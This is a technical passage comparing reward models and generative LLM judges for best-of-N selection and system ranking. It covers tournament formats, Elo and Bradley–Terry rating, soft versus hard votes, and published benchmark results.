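Published results suggest that a knockout can be nearly as accurate as a round robin. *Reward Reasoning Model* tested both formats with its trained pairwise judges, using eight solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition math problems. The round robin converted its results to Elo ratings and chose the highest-rated solution. The table shows how often each format chose a correct solution.

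| Judge | Knockout | Round robin with Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, one verdict per match | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, majority of eight | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| 32 billion parameters, one verdict per match | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 32 billion parameters, majority of eight | 90.4% | 90.5% |

Playing four times as many matches added at most 0.3 points. Errors probably did little harm here because a specialised maths model wrote the solutions, so many problems would have had several correct ones. When one correct solution knocks out another, the final answer is still right. Errors could do more harm if only one of the eight solutions were correct.

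The same judges also ran knockouts among 32 candidates on three sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. On average, the 32-billion-parameter judge picked a correct response 77.4% of the time, and 79.7% with five votes per match. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar reward model, picked one 55.8% of the time, and GPT-4o, working from a prompt, 56.0%. GPT-4o also writes verdicts, so written verdicts alone don't explain the result. The 32-billion-parameter judge had learned from many questions with verified answers, which probably accounts for part of its lead.

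Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *PairJudge RM*, adapted the knockout to maths problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 432,000 judgments written by Gemini 1.5 Flash. For each pair of solutions, the judge writes out its reasoning and marks each solution correct or incorrect. The tournament then runs as follows:

1. Solutions with the same final answer form a team, and only solutions from different teams meet.
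2. If the judge marks one solution correct and the other incorrect, the correct one advances.
3. If it marks both correct, one of them advances at random.
4. If it marks both incorrect, both drop out.
5. The tournament ends when one solution is left or all the remaining ones belong to the same team.

Eliminating both solutions when the judge rejects them saves matches and prevents a wrong answer from advancing merely because its opponent is also wrong. However, the software needs a fallback rule in case the judge rejects the last two solutions.

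Liu and colleagues compared this knockout method with eight reward models that return scores and with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no judge. They used solutions from three language models, with 16 to 64 solutions per problem. On MATH-500, a sample of competition problems, the knockout was right 73.0% of the time on average, majority voting 69.4% and the best of the scoring models 66.3%. On Olympiad Bench, a harder set, the figures were 33.9%, 32.8% and 30.0%, though majority voting beat the knockout in some of the individual tests.

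The comparison slightly favors the tournament over the scoring models. An answer that many solutions share enters the knockout many times, so it has more chances to survive. This gives the tournament some of the benefit of majority voting, while each scoring model picked its single highest-scoring solution. Adding up a reward model's scores for each final answer would give that model a similar benefit.

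A closer comparison in the same paper used a pointwise generative judge trained on the same problems with the same compute. This judge removed the solutions it labeled wrong, and majority voting chose among the rest. The pairwise judge with its knockout tournament scored only 0.6 to 0.7 points higher on MATH-500.

### Elo updates and match order

Counting wins is enough to rate the candidates when every pair meets equally often. If some candidates play more matches or face stronger opponents than others, the team needs a rating method that accounts for those differences.

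Elo ratings do this one match at a time. Before A meets B, the formula uses their current ratings, R_A and R_B, to predict A's expected result:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. After the match, A's rating changes in proportion to the difference between its actual result, S_A, and the expected one:

new R_A = R_A + K(S_A − E_A).

Here S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The constant K sets how far a single match can move the rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

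Because each update starts from the current ratings, the order of the matches affects the result. Suppose A and B both start at 1400, K is 32, and each wins one of two matches. If A wins first, the ratings become 1416 and 1384. A is now the favourite, with an expected result of 0.546, so it drops 17.5 points when it loses the second match. A finishes at 1398.5 and B at 1401.5. If B had won first, A would have finished ahead. Giving recent results more weight makes sense in chess because players improve or decline, but the quality of a fixed response doesn't depend on the order of its matches.

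*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues) tested how match order affects Elo ratings by simulating 1,000 matches between two models and reshuffling the results. When one model won at least 60% of the matches, a single order usually gave stable ratings. When the true win rate was close to 50%, a single order could rank the weaker model first, especially with a large K. Averaging the ratings over 100 orders mostly solved this problem.

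A small K can also produce the wrong ranking. In another simulation, model A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A and C never met. With K set to 1, Elo placed C above B, even after averaging over 100 match orders, because the ratings had moved too slowly from their starting values. With K set to 16 and the same averaging, the ranking was correct.

### Fitting all the matches at once

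A Bradley–Terry fit avoids both problems because it has no K and ignores the order of the matches. If candidate i has strength θᵢ, the probability that it beats j is pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), as in reward-model training. Let yᵢⱼ be the number of times i beat j. The likelihood of all the results is then the product over every pair:

L(θ) = ∏ pᵢⱼ^(yᵢⱼ) × pⱼᵢ^(yⱼᵢ), taken over all pairs i < j.

The fit finds the strengths that maximize L. At that point, each candidate's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A tie can count as half a win for each side. Multiplying the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, puts them on the Elo scale.

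The matches must connect all the candidates. Suppose A and B have played only each other, and C and D have played only each other. Adding 200 points to both A and B changes none of the predicted results, so the data can't show which pair is stronger. Elo software will still print four ratings, but the comparison between the two pairs will depend entirely on the starting values.

Even a connected schedule may not give finite ratings. If a candidate has won all its matches, raising its rating always improves the fit, so no finite value is best. The same happens when one group of candidates has won every match against the rest. A single knockout always has this problem because its champion never loses, and a scalar reward model's round robin on one prompt has it too. The usual remedies are to pool matches over many prompts or to add a small penalty for extreme ratings.

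Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, compared Bradley–Terry and sequential Elo on 244,978 human-judged matches between 57 models from Chatbot Arena. They looked at sets of three models in which A won most of its matches against B, and B won most of its matches against C. Bradley–Terry ranked the three in that order in 77% of cases, and sequential Elo did so in 68%.

Elo predicted matches the researchers had held back better, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.90 against 0.82. Daynauth and colleagues attribute this to uneven data, since some models had fewer than 1,000 matches and others more than 30,000. On a dataset with about 500 matches per model, both methods scored 0.87. A team that designs its own tournament can schedule the same number of matches for each model, which removes this reason to prefer Elo.

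Neither method always gives the top rating to a Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats every other head to head. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) shows that Elo can rank another candidate higher. In one of its examples, with five voters, C beats both A and B by three votes to two, while A beats B by four to one. If we treat every vote as a match, A and C have six wins each, so a Bradley–Terry fit rates them equally even though C won both its contests. If A had beaten B by five to none, A would have come first. The paper proposes a different fitting method that always gives a Condorcet winner the highest rating. For best-of-N selection, a simpler precaution is to check the results for each pair before accepting the top-rated candidate.

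### Hard and soft votes

The matches so far have used hard votes, which record a win, a loss or a tie. A soft vote gives each side a fraction of a win that reflects how strongly the judge prefers it. For a reward model, the fraction is the sigmoid (σ) of the difference in scores. For a generative judge, it can be the probability the judge assigns to a verdict for that side, averaged over both presentation orders, or the share of repeated verdicts that favour that side.

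The choice between hard and soft votes matters most when a preference is small but consistent. Suppose a reward model scores system A above system B by 0.1 on every prompt. A gets 100% of the hard votes, and a Bradley–Terry fit to those votes alone would make its lead infinite. Since σ(0.1) = 0.525, A gets only 52.5% of the soft votes, a lead of about 17 Elo points.

Soft votes can also reverse a ranking, because they take account of how much better a system is as well as how often it is better. If the reward model scores A 3 points higher on 40% of prompts and B 0.1 points higher on the other 60%, B wins 60% of the hard votes and leads by about 70 Elo points. With soft votes, A gets 0.4 × 0.953 + 0.6 × 0.475 = 67% and leads by about 120.

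Soft votes are reliable only if the differences behind them are the right size. If a reward model's score differences are all twice as large as the evidence justifies, the soft votes will be too extreme, while the hard votes will stay the same. A generative model's verdict probabilities have a similar weakness after written reasoning, which pushes them towards 0 or 1. Calculating the ranking with both soft and hard votes is worthwhile, particularly when two systems are close.

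Xu and colleagues compared the methods in a round robin among 20 systems, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and the Chatbot Arena ranking as reference. Kendall's tau was 0.684 with soft votes, 0.663 with hard votes and 0.674 with hard votes and a tie band. The difference of 0.021 between soft and hard votes is small, since it means that soft votes put only about two more of the 190 pairs of systems in the right order.

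### Ranking many systems with fewer matches

Ranking systems by round robin takes many matches, because every pair of systems must meet on every prompt. With 19 systems and 500 prompts, that is 85,500 matches. Many public rankings reduce this number by comparing each system with one fixed baseline, which takes only 9,500 matches.

When every system is compared with a single baseline, the ranking depends on which baseline is used. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 systems as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the systems held the same position in all 20 rankings. Replacing the usual AlpacaEval baseline with a round robin and a Bradley–Terry fit raised Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena from 0.632 to 0.684, which is about five more pairs in the right order. In the same test, correcting for the judge's bias on response length helped more than adding matches. It raised tau to 0.821 with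 the single baseline, or about 18 more pairs, and to 0.863 with the round robin.

*Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues) replaces the baseline with a knockout tournament for each prompt, using a new random draw each time. It then pools the matches from all the prompts and fits Bradley–Terry ratings. For 19 systems and 500 prompts, this takes 9,000 matches, 500 fewer than the baseline method. A system that loses early on one prompt plays again on the next, so no single draw matters much. Stronger systems survive longer and play more matches, so the ratings near the bottom are based on less evidence.

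Son and colleagues tested the method with several judges and used Chatbot Arena as the reference. The table shows the median Spearman correlation over 500 trials. Spearman correlation is another measure of agreement between two rankings, and it equals 1 when they are identical.

| Judge and number of prompts | Fixed baseline | Arena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 50 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| GPT-4o, 250 | 0.963 | 0.960 |
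| GPT-4o, 500 | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 500 | 0.912 | 0.933 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 500 | 0.820 | 0.850 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 500 | 0.756 | 0.811 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 500 | 0.592 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 500 | 0.089 | −0.124 |

Arena-Lite's improvement was small with GPT-4o and larger with the 7- and 8-billion-parameter judges, but it did worse with the two smallest judges. The choice of judge mattered far more than the choice of format.

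Xu and colleagues propose a Swiss-style alternative called SWIM, which adds systems to the ranking one at a time. A new system first meets a random opponent from those already ranked, on every prompt, and SWIM refits the Bradley–Terry ratings. The system then meets the opponent with the closest rating, and this process repeats until it has played about log₂ M opponents, where M is the number already ranked. Most of its matches are therefore against systems of similar strength, where the order is least certain. Ranking 20 systems takes 65 pairings instead of the 190 in a round robin. SWIM agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the full round robin did, although they did not test it with the correction for length.

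The two papers suggest different ways to add one new system to an existing ranking. SWIM would place it among 20 others with five pairings. Son and colleagues tried a similar placement method, modelled on binary search, and found it less reliable than comparing the new system only with the top-ranked one. SWIM recalculates the ratings after every pairing, so an early mistake may do less damage than in a binary search. Neither paper tests the other's method, but a team with an existing round robin could compare them using its own judge, by removing one system at a time and checking which method puts it back in the right place.

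## Which judge ranks better in published tests

Neither reward models nor generative models are consistently better at judging single pairs or at best-of-N selection. Which kind does better varies with the subject, the size of the judge and the age of the models. The best judges of both kinds have performed nearly equally at ranking whole systems. Many of the published tables compare models from 2024, so a lead in those tables is weak evidence about current judges.

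### Picking the better of two responses

JudgeBench tests both kinds of judge on 350 pairs of GPT-4o responses, each with one response verified as correct and one as incorrect. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for six of the judges that Tan and colleagues tested. The prompted judges had instructions to write their own answer before comparing the two responses.

| Judge | Kind | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | All pairs |
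|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 59.1 | 64.3 | 76.8 | 50.0 | 62.3 |
| Skywork's 70B judge | Trained generative | 55.8 | 55.1 | 73.2 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Prompted | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

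An 8-billion-parameter reward model beat GPT-4o by almost six points, and the larger Skywork reward model matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, beat the best reward model by more than 16 points. Even at its lowest effort setting, it scored 70.6%. The gap was widest in coding, where o3-mini got all 42 pairs right and four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%, no better than chance. Smaller gaps in the table mean little because each overall figure has a margin of error of about five points.

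Tan and colleagues count a pairwise judge as wrong if its verdicts on the two orders of a pair contradict each other, which explains some of the reward models' lead over the weaker generative judges. Under this rule, a pairwise judge that chose at random each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, and one that always picked the first response would score zero. A reward model that scored responses at random would get 50%. Tan and colleagues use 50% as the baseline for every judge, so they place all the trained generative judges they tested, except Skywork's, well below random guessing. Those judges scored between 13% and 40%, which shows that they are weak or inconsistent but not that their verdicts are worse than chance.

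Among three judges built on Llama-3.1-8B, the prompted model scored 40.9%, Skywork's generative judge 53.4% and Skywork's reward model 62.3%. Both kinds of training probably helped, but some of the reward model's nine-point lead over the generative judge may come from contradictions that a different scoring rule would count as half a point.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the responses. Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy as a judge was 44.8% on these pairs, 20 points lower than on GPT-4o's. GPT-4o scored 53.9%, slightly below its result on its own pairs, and moved ahead of Claude. Test results on one model's outputs may therefore be a poor guide to how well a judge will rank another's, especially if the judge and the writer are the same model.

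### Newer tables with older judges

Two papers from 2026 compare almost the same judges on RewardBench and RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to catch judges that reward style over content. Chen and colleagues trained a generative judge they call STEP-GRM. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues trained a judge to list the differences between two responses before choosing. The table combines some of their results, in percent.

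| Judge | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 93.8 | 67.3 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 90.4 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 86.7 | 72.5 |
| JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B | Trained generative | 82.2 | 74.4 |
| STEP-GRM-Qwen3-8B | Trained generative | 87.2 | 75.7 |
| RIGHTDIFF-Qwen3-8B | Trained generative | 86.1 | 76.1 |

The reward models lead on RewardBench, and the generative judges lead on RM-Bench. This may be partly because of how RewardBench builds its pairs. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two responses in each pair come from different models, so a judge can often identify the better one from its style or formatting. RM-Bench penalises judges that rely on those cues.

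The prompted judges in both papers are Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, GPT-4o from August 2024 and Llama-3.1-70B, and the reward models are about as old. *RIGHTDIFF* also reports a larger win because it leaves out Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the strongest reward model in the other paper. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the *RIGHTDIFF* judge leads the listed reward models by 2.0 points, but it would lead the omitted one by only 0.5.

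Newer reward models do much better on RM-Bench. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports these results:

| Judge | Kind | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| RRM-32B | Trained generative | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| RationaleRM-Qwen3-30B | Trained generative | 87.1 | 82.0 |
| Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B | Generative with written criteria | 88.1 | 80.9 |

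RRM-32B, the 32-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, beat an older Skywork reward model by more than 20 points in knockouts. Here, a reward model a quarter of its size scores higher than RRM-32B on both benchmarks. The smaller model also scores 84.1% on RewardBench 2, ahead of Auto-Rubric's 82.3%. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), several language models wrote the responses in RewardBench 2, so judges can again use style to identify the correct answers.

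The new reward models may have learned from better data, but also from material similar to the tests. Tan and colleagues suspect such contamination on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, where the strongest model scored 97%, while the top reward models scored only 64% on JudgeBench. JudgeBench has been public since 2024, so a high score on it is less convincing today than it would have been at release.

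A generative judge's explanation is poor evidence that its verdict is right. Chen and colleagues tested their judge on the HelpSteer3 validation set before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final choice. Verdict accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the judge's reasons became less sound, with accuracy on individual criteria, such as whether a response was complete, falling from 58.6% to 54.3%. Comparisons between judges should therefore score the verdicts rather than the explanations.

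### Choosing the best of several responses

JETTS, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, tests judges at best-of-N selection on mathematics, programming and instruction following. For each prompt, one language model writes ten responses, one greedy (always taking the most likely next token) and nine by random sampling. The pairwise judges run a full round robin, comparing every pair of responses in both presentation orders, for 90 verdicts per prompt. When the two verdicts on a pair contradict each other, each response gets half a point.

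The measure compares the judge's choices with the greedy responses, which need no judge at all:

helpfulness = (judge − greedy) / (best possible − greedy).

For example, Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answers to GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, were right 85.7% of the time. Picking a correct answer whenever one of the ten was correct would have raised this to 96.4%. The best reward model reached 90.4%, gaining 4.7 of the possible 10.7 points, for a helpfulness of 0.44. SFR-Judge 70B, a trained generative judge, reached 93.7%, for a helpfulness of 0.75. A negative helpfulness means that using the judge gave worse results than taking the greedy response.

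Averaged over all datasets and all the models that wrote responses, the results were much lower:

| Judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
| Best reward model | 0.113 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 |
| Random choice | −0.193 |

Two 70-billion-parameter generative judges beat the best reward model, but every smaller generative judge did worse than it. The reward models had 8 or 27 billion parameters and read one response in each of ten calls per prompt. The generative judges read two responses in each of 90 calls, which is up to 18 times as much text. A 70-billion-parameter model also needs about 2.6 times as much compute per token as a 27-billion-parameter one. With short prompts, the large judges therefore used roughly 45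 times as much compute as the largest reward model, not counting the text they generated. The test doesn't show whether the reward model would have caught up if that compute had gone into a larger model or more candidates.

Nearly all the judges, including the reward models, helped most with instruction following and less with mathematics. They mostly lowered performance on programming, where the responses they chose were worse on average than the greedy one. On the two maths datasets with answers that software can extract, no generative judge reliably beat simple voting, which picks the most common final answer among the ten responses.

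Accuracy on pairs did not predict these results well. Skywork-Critic 8B scores only about four points below the 70B version on RewardBench, but in JETTS the 70B version was more than four times as helpful. All ten responses to a JETTS prompt come from one model, so differences in style do little to help a judge rank them.

The generative judges usually did better in pairwise matches than when they graded each response from 1 to 5. When grading, they gave so many high grades that many responses tied for the top, and some judges gave all ten responses the same grade. The chosen responses could have been close to the best available or very poor, depending on how the ties were broken.

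### How a good correlation can hide poor choices

Landesberg tested GPT-5 as a judge on four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Its grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But selecting responses with it captured only 21% of the gain that always choosing the best response would give over choosing at random. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

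For example, suppose there are three prompts with two responses each, and the judge gives both responses to a prompt the same grade.

| Prompt | Quality of response A | Quality of response B | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30 | 30 |

Across all six responses, the correlation between quality and grade is 0.98. But the judge can't tell A from B on any prompt, so it chooses at random. Its choices average 0.55 in quality, the same as without a judge, while the best choices would average 0.60, so it captures none of the possible gain. If the grade for A on the first prompt rose to 95, the judge would choose correctly there and capture a third of the gain, but the correlation would still be 0.98.

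Landesberg's data showed the same pattern, but less strongly. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's grades. After subtracting each prompt's average, the correlation between the two fell from 0.47 to 0.27. This within-prompt correlation is more useful for judging best-of-N selection, and Landesberg estimates that it must reach about 0.4 for the gains to be worthwhile.

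Easy candidates can also make a judge look better. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each set, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the gain to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the good responses apart. The candidates in a test should be as close in quality to one another as the ones the judge will compare in use.

Asking for pairwise verdicts instead of grades gave mixed results. With two candidates, it raised GPT-5's share of the gain from 21% to 61%, though 500 of the 7,000 pairs in that test were easy. In a full round robin among four candidates, pairwise verdicts did worse than grades, lowering the share from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite pattern on most of their datasets. Landesberg's round robins covered only 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5, and GPT-5's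 80% with grades is so far from its 21% in the main test that the exact figures deserve little weight. A team choosing between the two protocols will have to test both on its own task.

The share of the gain also varied widely between judges, from 19% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69% for GPT-5.2 on a shared sample of 500 prompts. These figures measure agreement with the dataset's own reference scores, which Landesberg did not check against new human votes.

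The study didn't test a reward model, so it can't settle which kind of judge chooses better. Reward models almost never tie, so they avoid GPT-5's problem with ties. They can still share its other problem, because their raw scores also contain information about the prompt, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment showed. So a correlation pooled over many prompts can overstate how well either kind of judge chooses.

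Zhou and colleagues measure gains relative to the greedy response, while Landesberg measures them relative to a random choice, so their percentages are not directly comparable. A rough conversion of the JETTS averages to Landesberg's scale gives 26% of the possible gain for the best reward model and 31% for the best generative judge.

### Ordering whole systems

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) compared 8 reward models with 10 prompted language models as judges of whole systems. Each judge assessed the responses of 63 systems to 500 difficult prompts, and the researchers compared each judge's ranking of the systems with the Chatbot Arena ranking for hard English prompts.

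The best generative judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, while GPT-4o reached 0.82 and Llama-3.1-405B reached 0.81. Three reward models about a ninth the size of Qwen2.5-72B, with 8 billion parameters each, had similar scores: URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B reached 0.82, ArmoRM 0.80 and Skywork 0.79. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.82 means the judge puts 91% of pairs of systems in the same order as the voters.

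This comparison slightly favoured the generative judges. Gera and colleagues tried four ways of prompting each language model and four ways of combining the scores, then listed each model's best result. That gave a language model up to 16 chances to match the reference ranking, while a reward model had four. A lead of 0.01 is therefore no reason to prefer a generative judge, especially when it costs much more per response.

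The prompting method mattered nearly as much as the choice of language model. Asking for a grade, either a number from 0 to 100 or one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", generally gave better rankings than asking whether a response beat one from a fixed baseline, GPT-4. GPT-4o was the main exception. In JETTS, by contrast, pairwise verdicts were usually better. One likely reason is that ties between grades matter less when the grades are averaged over 500 prompts than when picking the best of ten responses, where a tie for first place leaves the choice to chance. The fixed baseline also gave each system only one opponent.

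Gera and colleagues found that judges with higher RewardBench scores did not always produce better rankings of systems. Bias may be part of the reason, since most judges consistently overrated certain systems, such as Athene-70B. Judges that were more prone to favour or penalise particular systems tended to produce worse rankings (correlation −0.56).

Some judges also exaggerated the differences between systems. When people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. This did not hurt the order, and judges with more extreme win rates tended to rank systems better (correlation 0.55). But the gap between two ratings can be too large even when the order is right.

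All these judges date from 2024, and the voters saw different prompts from the ones the judges assessed. Two judges with the same tau can also put different pairs of systems in the wrong order, so the close result doesn't mean that the judges are interchangeable. Han and Kim's preregistered study found that swapping the judge changed the ranking.

### Arena's reward model in place of voters

Arena, the organisation behind the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, now uses a reward model to rank new systems before people have voted on them. Its method, AutoEval, scores each response separately with a model trained on millions of the site's own votes. For each new system it works as follows:

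1. Arena samples real prompts from its site, together with responses that other systems gave.
2. The new system answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both responses to each prompt, and the software turns the difference into a soft vote.
4. Arena combines these soft votes with the human votes on the other systems and fits the ratings with its usual method.

A provisional ranking takes less than an hour, and Arena updates it once enough people have voted. According to Arena, its text reward model predicts human preferences "8–10% more accurately" than the generative judges GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. Arena doesn't specify whether that means percentage points or a relative improvement. If the generative judges were right 70% of the time, the reward model would be right 78–80% of the time if Arena means percentage points, or about 76–77% if it means a relative improvement.

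Arena also tested how well AutoEval ranks systems. It trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released later. The rank correlation with the human ranking was above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the two models' ratings differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15.

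These differences are small. On the usual 400-point Elo scale, a 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of matches. Distinguishing that from an even contest at the 95% confidence level would take about 4,600 direct votes, without ties. Arena notes that human voting can't separate models within 5 points of each other either. AutoEval can find such narrow gaps only because it pools very many votes and because its reward model's errors seem to be spread fairly evenly across systems.

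However, Arena is reporting on its own product and measuring the judges against its own voters' preferences. The reward model was trained on those voters' past votes, on prompts from the same site, while the generative judges presumably worked from general instructions. The result is good evidence that training on a population's past votes helps predict its future votes, but not that the higher-ranked models are more often correct or that another company's users would agree with the ranking.

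The comparison also omits the most informative alternative, a generative judge trained on the same votes. Arena compares the two kinds of judge only on individual votes and gives no rank correlation for GPT-5 or Gemini, so readers can't tell how much of the 8–10% advantage remains after averaging over thousands of prompts. In *JuStRank*, very different judges had rank correlations within a few hundredths of each other.

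### Ranking well and training well

Teams often choose a judge so they can train a language model with its verdicts, but ranking responses well doesn't guarantee that a judge will train a good model. Frick and colleagues tried to test this link in 2024 with their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. They trained a language model on the preferences of each of several reward models, had people vote on the resulting models' responses, and checked which measures of the reward models had predicted those votes. The reward models are now outdated, but the design is still useful because it tests how well each measure predicts the results of training.

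A more recent experiment suggests that the link can be weak. *RRC* found generative judges clearly better at ranking responses, but when it used both kinds of judge to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, the generative judges brought only marginal improvements. The reward was the probability the judge gave to its preferred verdict. When the judge had reasoned in writing first, this probability could show which response won but little about how much better it was, which the training method needed.

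### Where each kind of judge tends to win

A reward model predicts people's preferences better than a generative model when it has learned from those people's earlier votes on similar prompts. Arena's result is the best recent example. The advantage may come more from the votes than from the form of output, since Mahan and colleagues found that scalar and generative judges trained on the same data were about equally accurate on familiar pairs. When the two are equally accurate, the reward model takes much less compute to run.

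When one response is verifiably correct and the other is not, a strong reasoning model has often judged better than a trained reward model, as o3-mini did on JudgeBench. A generative judge has to understand the problem, and Tan and colleagues found that its accuracy was close to how often it solved the same questions itself. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. A team can therefore roughly estimate a prompted judge's accuracy by having it answer a sample of the prompts.

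The estimate is less reliable within a single subject. In mathematics, GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the problems but judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly, perhaps because an error is easier to spot than to avoid. In coding, Claude solved 88.1% of the problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly. Running tests is a better way to choose between programs than using either kind of judge.

A judge's performance on new tasks is harder to predict, because training on preferences can help on one task and hurt on another. In JETTS, trained 8-billion-parameter judges did better than the untrained Llama-3.1-8B on instruction following but worse on programming, some of them by a wide margin. Zhou and colleagues also had judges assess unfinished solutions step by step, which none of the generative judges was designed to do. The best generative judge, with 70 billion parameters, reached a helpfulness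 of 0.138. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained to score individual steps in mathematics reached 0.195 and was also useful on code.

A generative judge is easier to adapt when no suitable training data exist. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences between legal answers, notes that scalar reward models usually read the prompt and response without judging instructions. A law firm could tell a generative judge to mark down answers that cite the wrong jurisdiction. To get the same behaviour from a scalar model, the firm would normally have to collect examples and retrain the model.

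## How the judge's errors change the result

Judges of both kinds get many close pairs wrong. Whether this changes the order of two systems depends on how the wrong verdicts are divided between them. Suppose system A gave the better response on a share q of prompts and system B on the rest. A loses some matches that it deserved to win and wins some that it deserved to lose, so

A's observed win rate = q − (wrong verdicts for B) + (wrong verdicts for A),

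with both kinds of error measured as shares of all matches.

### Noise narrows the gap

A noisy judge is right with the same probability, a, whichever system is better. Its wrong verdicts for B make up q(1 − a) of the matches and its wrong verdicts for A make up (1 − q)(1 − a), which gives

observed win rate = 1/2 + (2a − 1)(q − 1/2).

A's true lead over an even split is q − 1/2, and the judge's errors multiply it by 2a − 1. The lead is unchanged if the judge is perfect and disappears if the judge guesses at random. At any accuracy in between, A stays ahead by a smaller margin. For example, with q = 0.60 and a = 0.70, A's observed win rate is 0.54. Out of 100 matches, the judge wrongly gives 18 to B and 12 to A, because A has more wins to lose.

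The judge's errors leave the contestants in the right order but shrink the lead, so it takes more matches to detect. If the judge picks the correct winner with probability a, the number of matches needed grows by a factor of about 1/(2a − 1)², shown here for a true win rate of q = 0.60.

| Judge's accuracy | A's observed win rate | Matches needed, relative to a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 1.6 |
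| 80% | 56% | 2.8 |
| 70% | 54% | 6.3 |
| 60% | 52% | 25 |
| 55% | 51% | 100 |

A perfect judge needs about 190 matches for an 80% chance of detecting A's lead at the usual 5% threshold, and the 70% judge needs about 1,220. If noise is the only problem, a cheaper judge can be better value. A reward model with 70% accuracy needs 2.25 times as many matches as a generative judge with 80%, but it often costs less than half as much per match. The extra matches have to come from new prompts because a reward model gives the same verdict when it sees the same pair again.

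Noise also shrinks rating gaps. A's true win rate of 0.60 is worth 70 Elo points, but only 28 under the 70% judge, so rating gaps from different judges aren't comparable. Noise of this kind can't enlarge a gap, so it doesn't explain why some of Gera and colleagues' judges exaggerated the differences between systems. Either the judges' errors favoured the stronger system, or the human votes were noisier than the judges and understated the gap.

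With more than two systems, noise is guaranteed to preserve the order in a full round robin only if the judge is equally accurate on every pair. Suppose A is better than B on 52% of prompts and better than C on 60%, while B is better than C on 70%. B has the highest average win rate, 59%, and A has 56%. Suppose also that the judge isn't biased toward either system in any match. If it is perfect in A's matches but only 60% accurate between B and C, perhaps because those two write alike, B's average falls to 51% and A moves into first place.

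### Bias can reverse the order

A biased judge is more accurate when one particular system gave the better response. Suppose it is right 65% of the time when A's response is better and 85% of the time when B's is. The table compares this judge with the noisy judge over 100 prompts, where A gave the better response on 60.

| | Noisy judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts for A, out of 60 | 42 | 39 |
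| Correct verdicts for B, out of 40 | 28 | 34 |
| Wrong verdicts for A | 12 | 6 |
| A's total wins | 54 | 45 |
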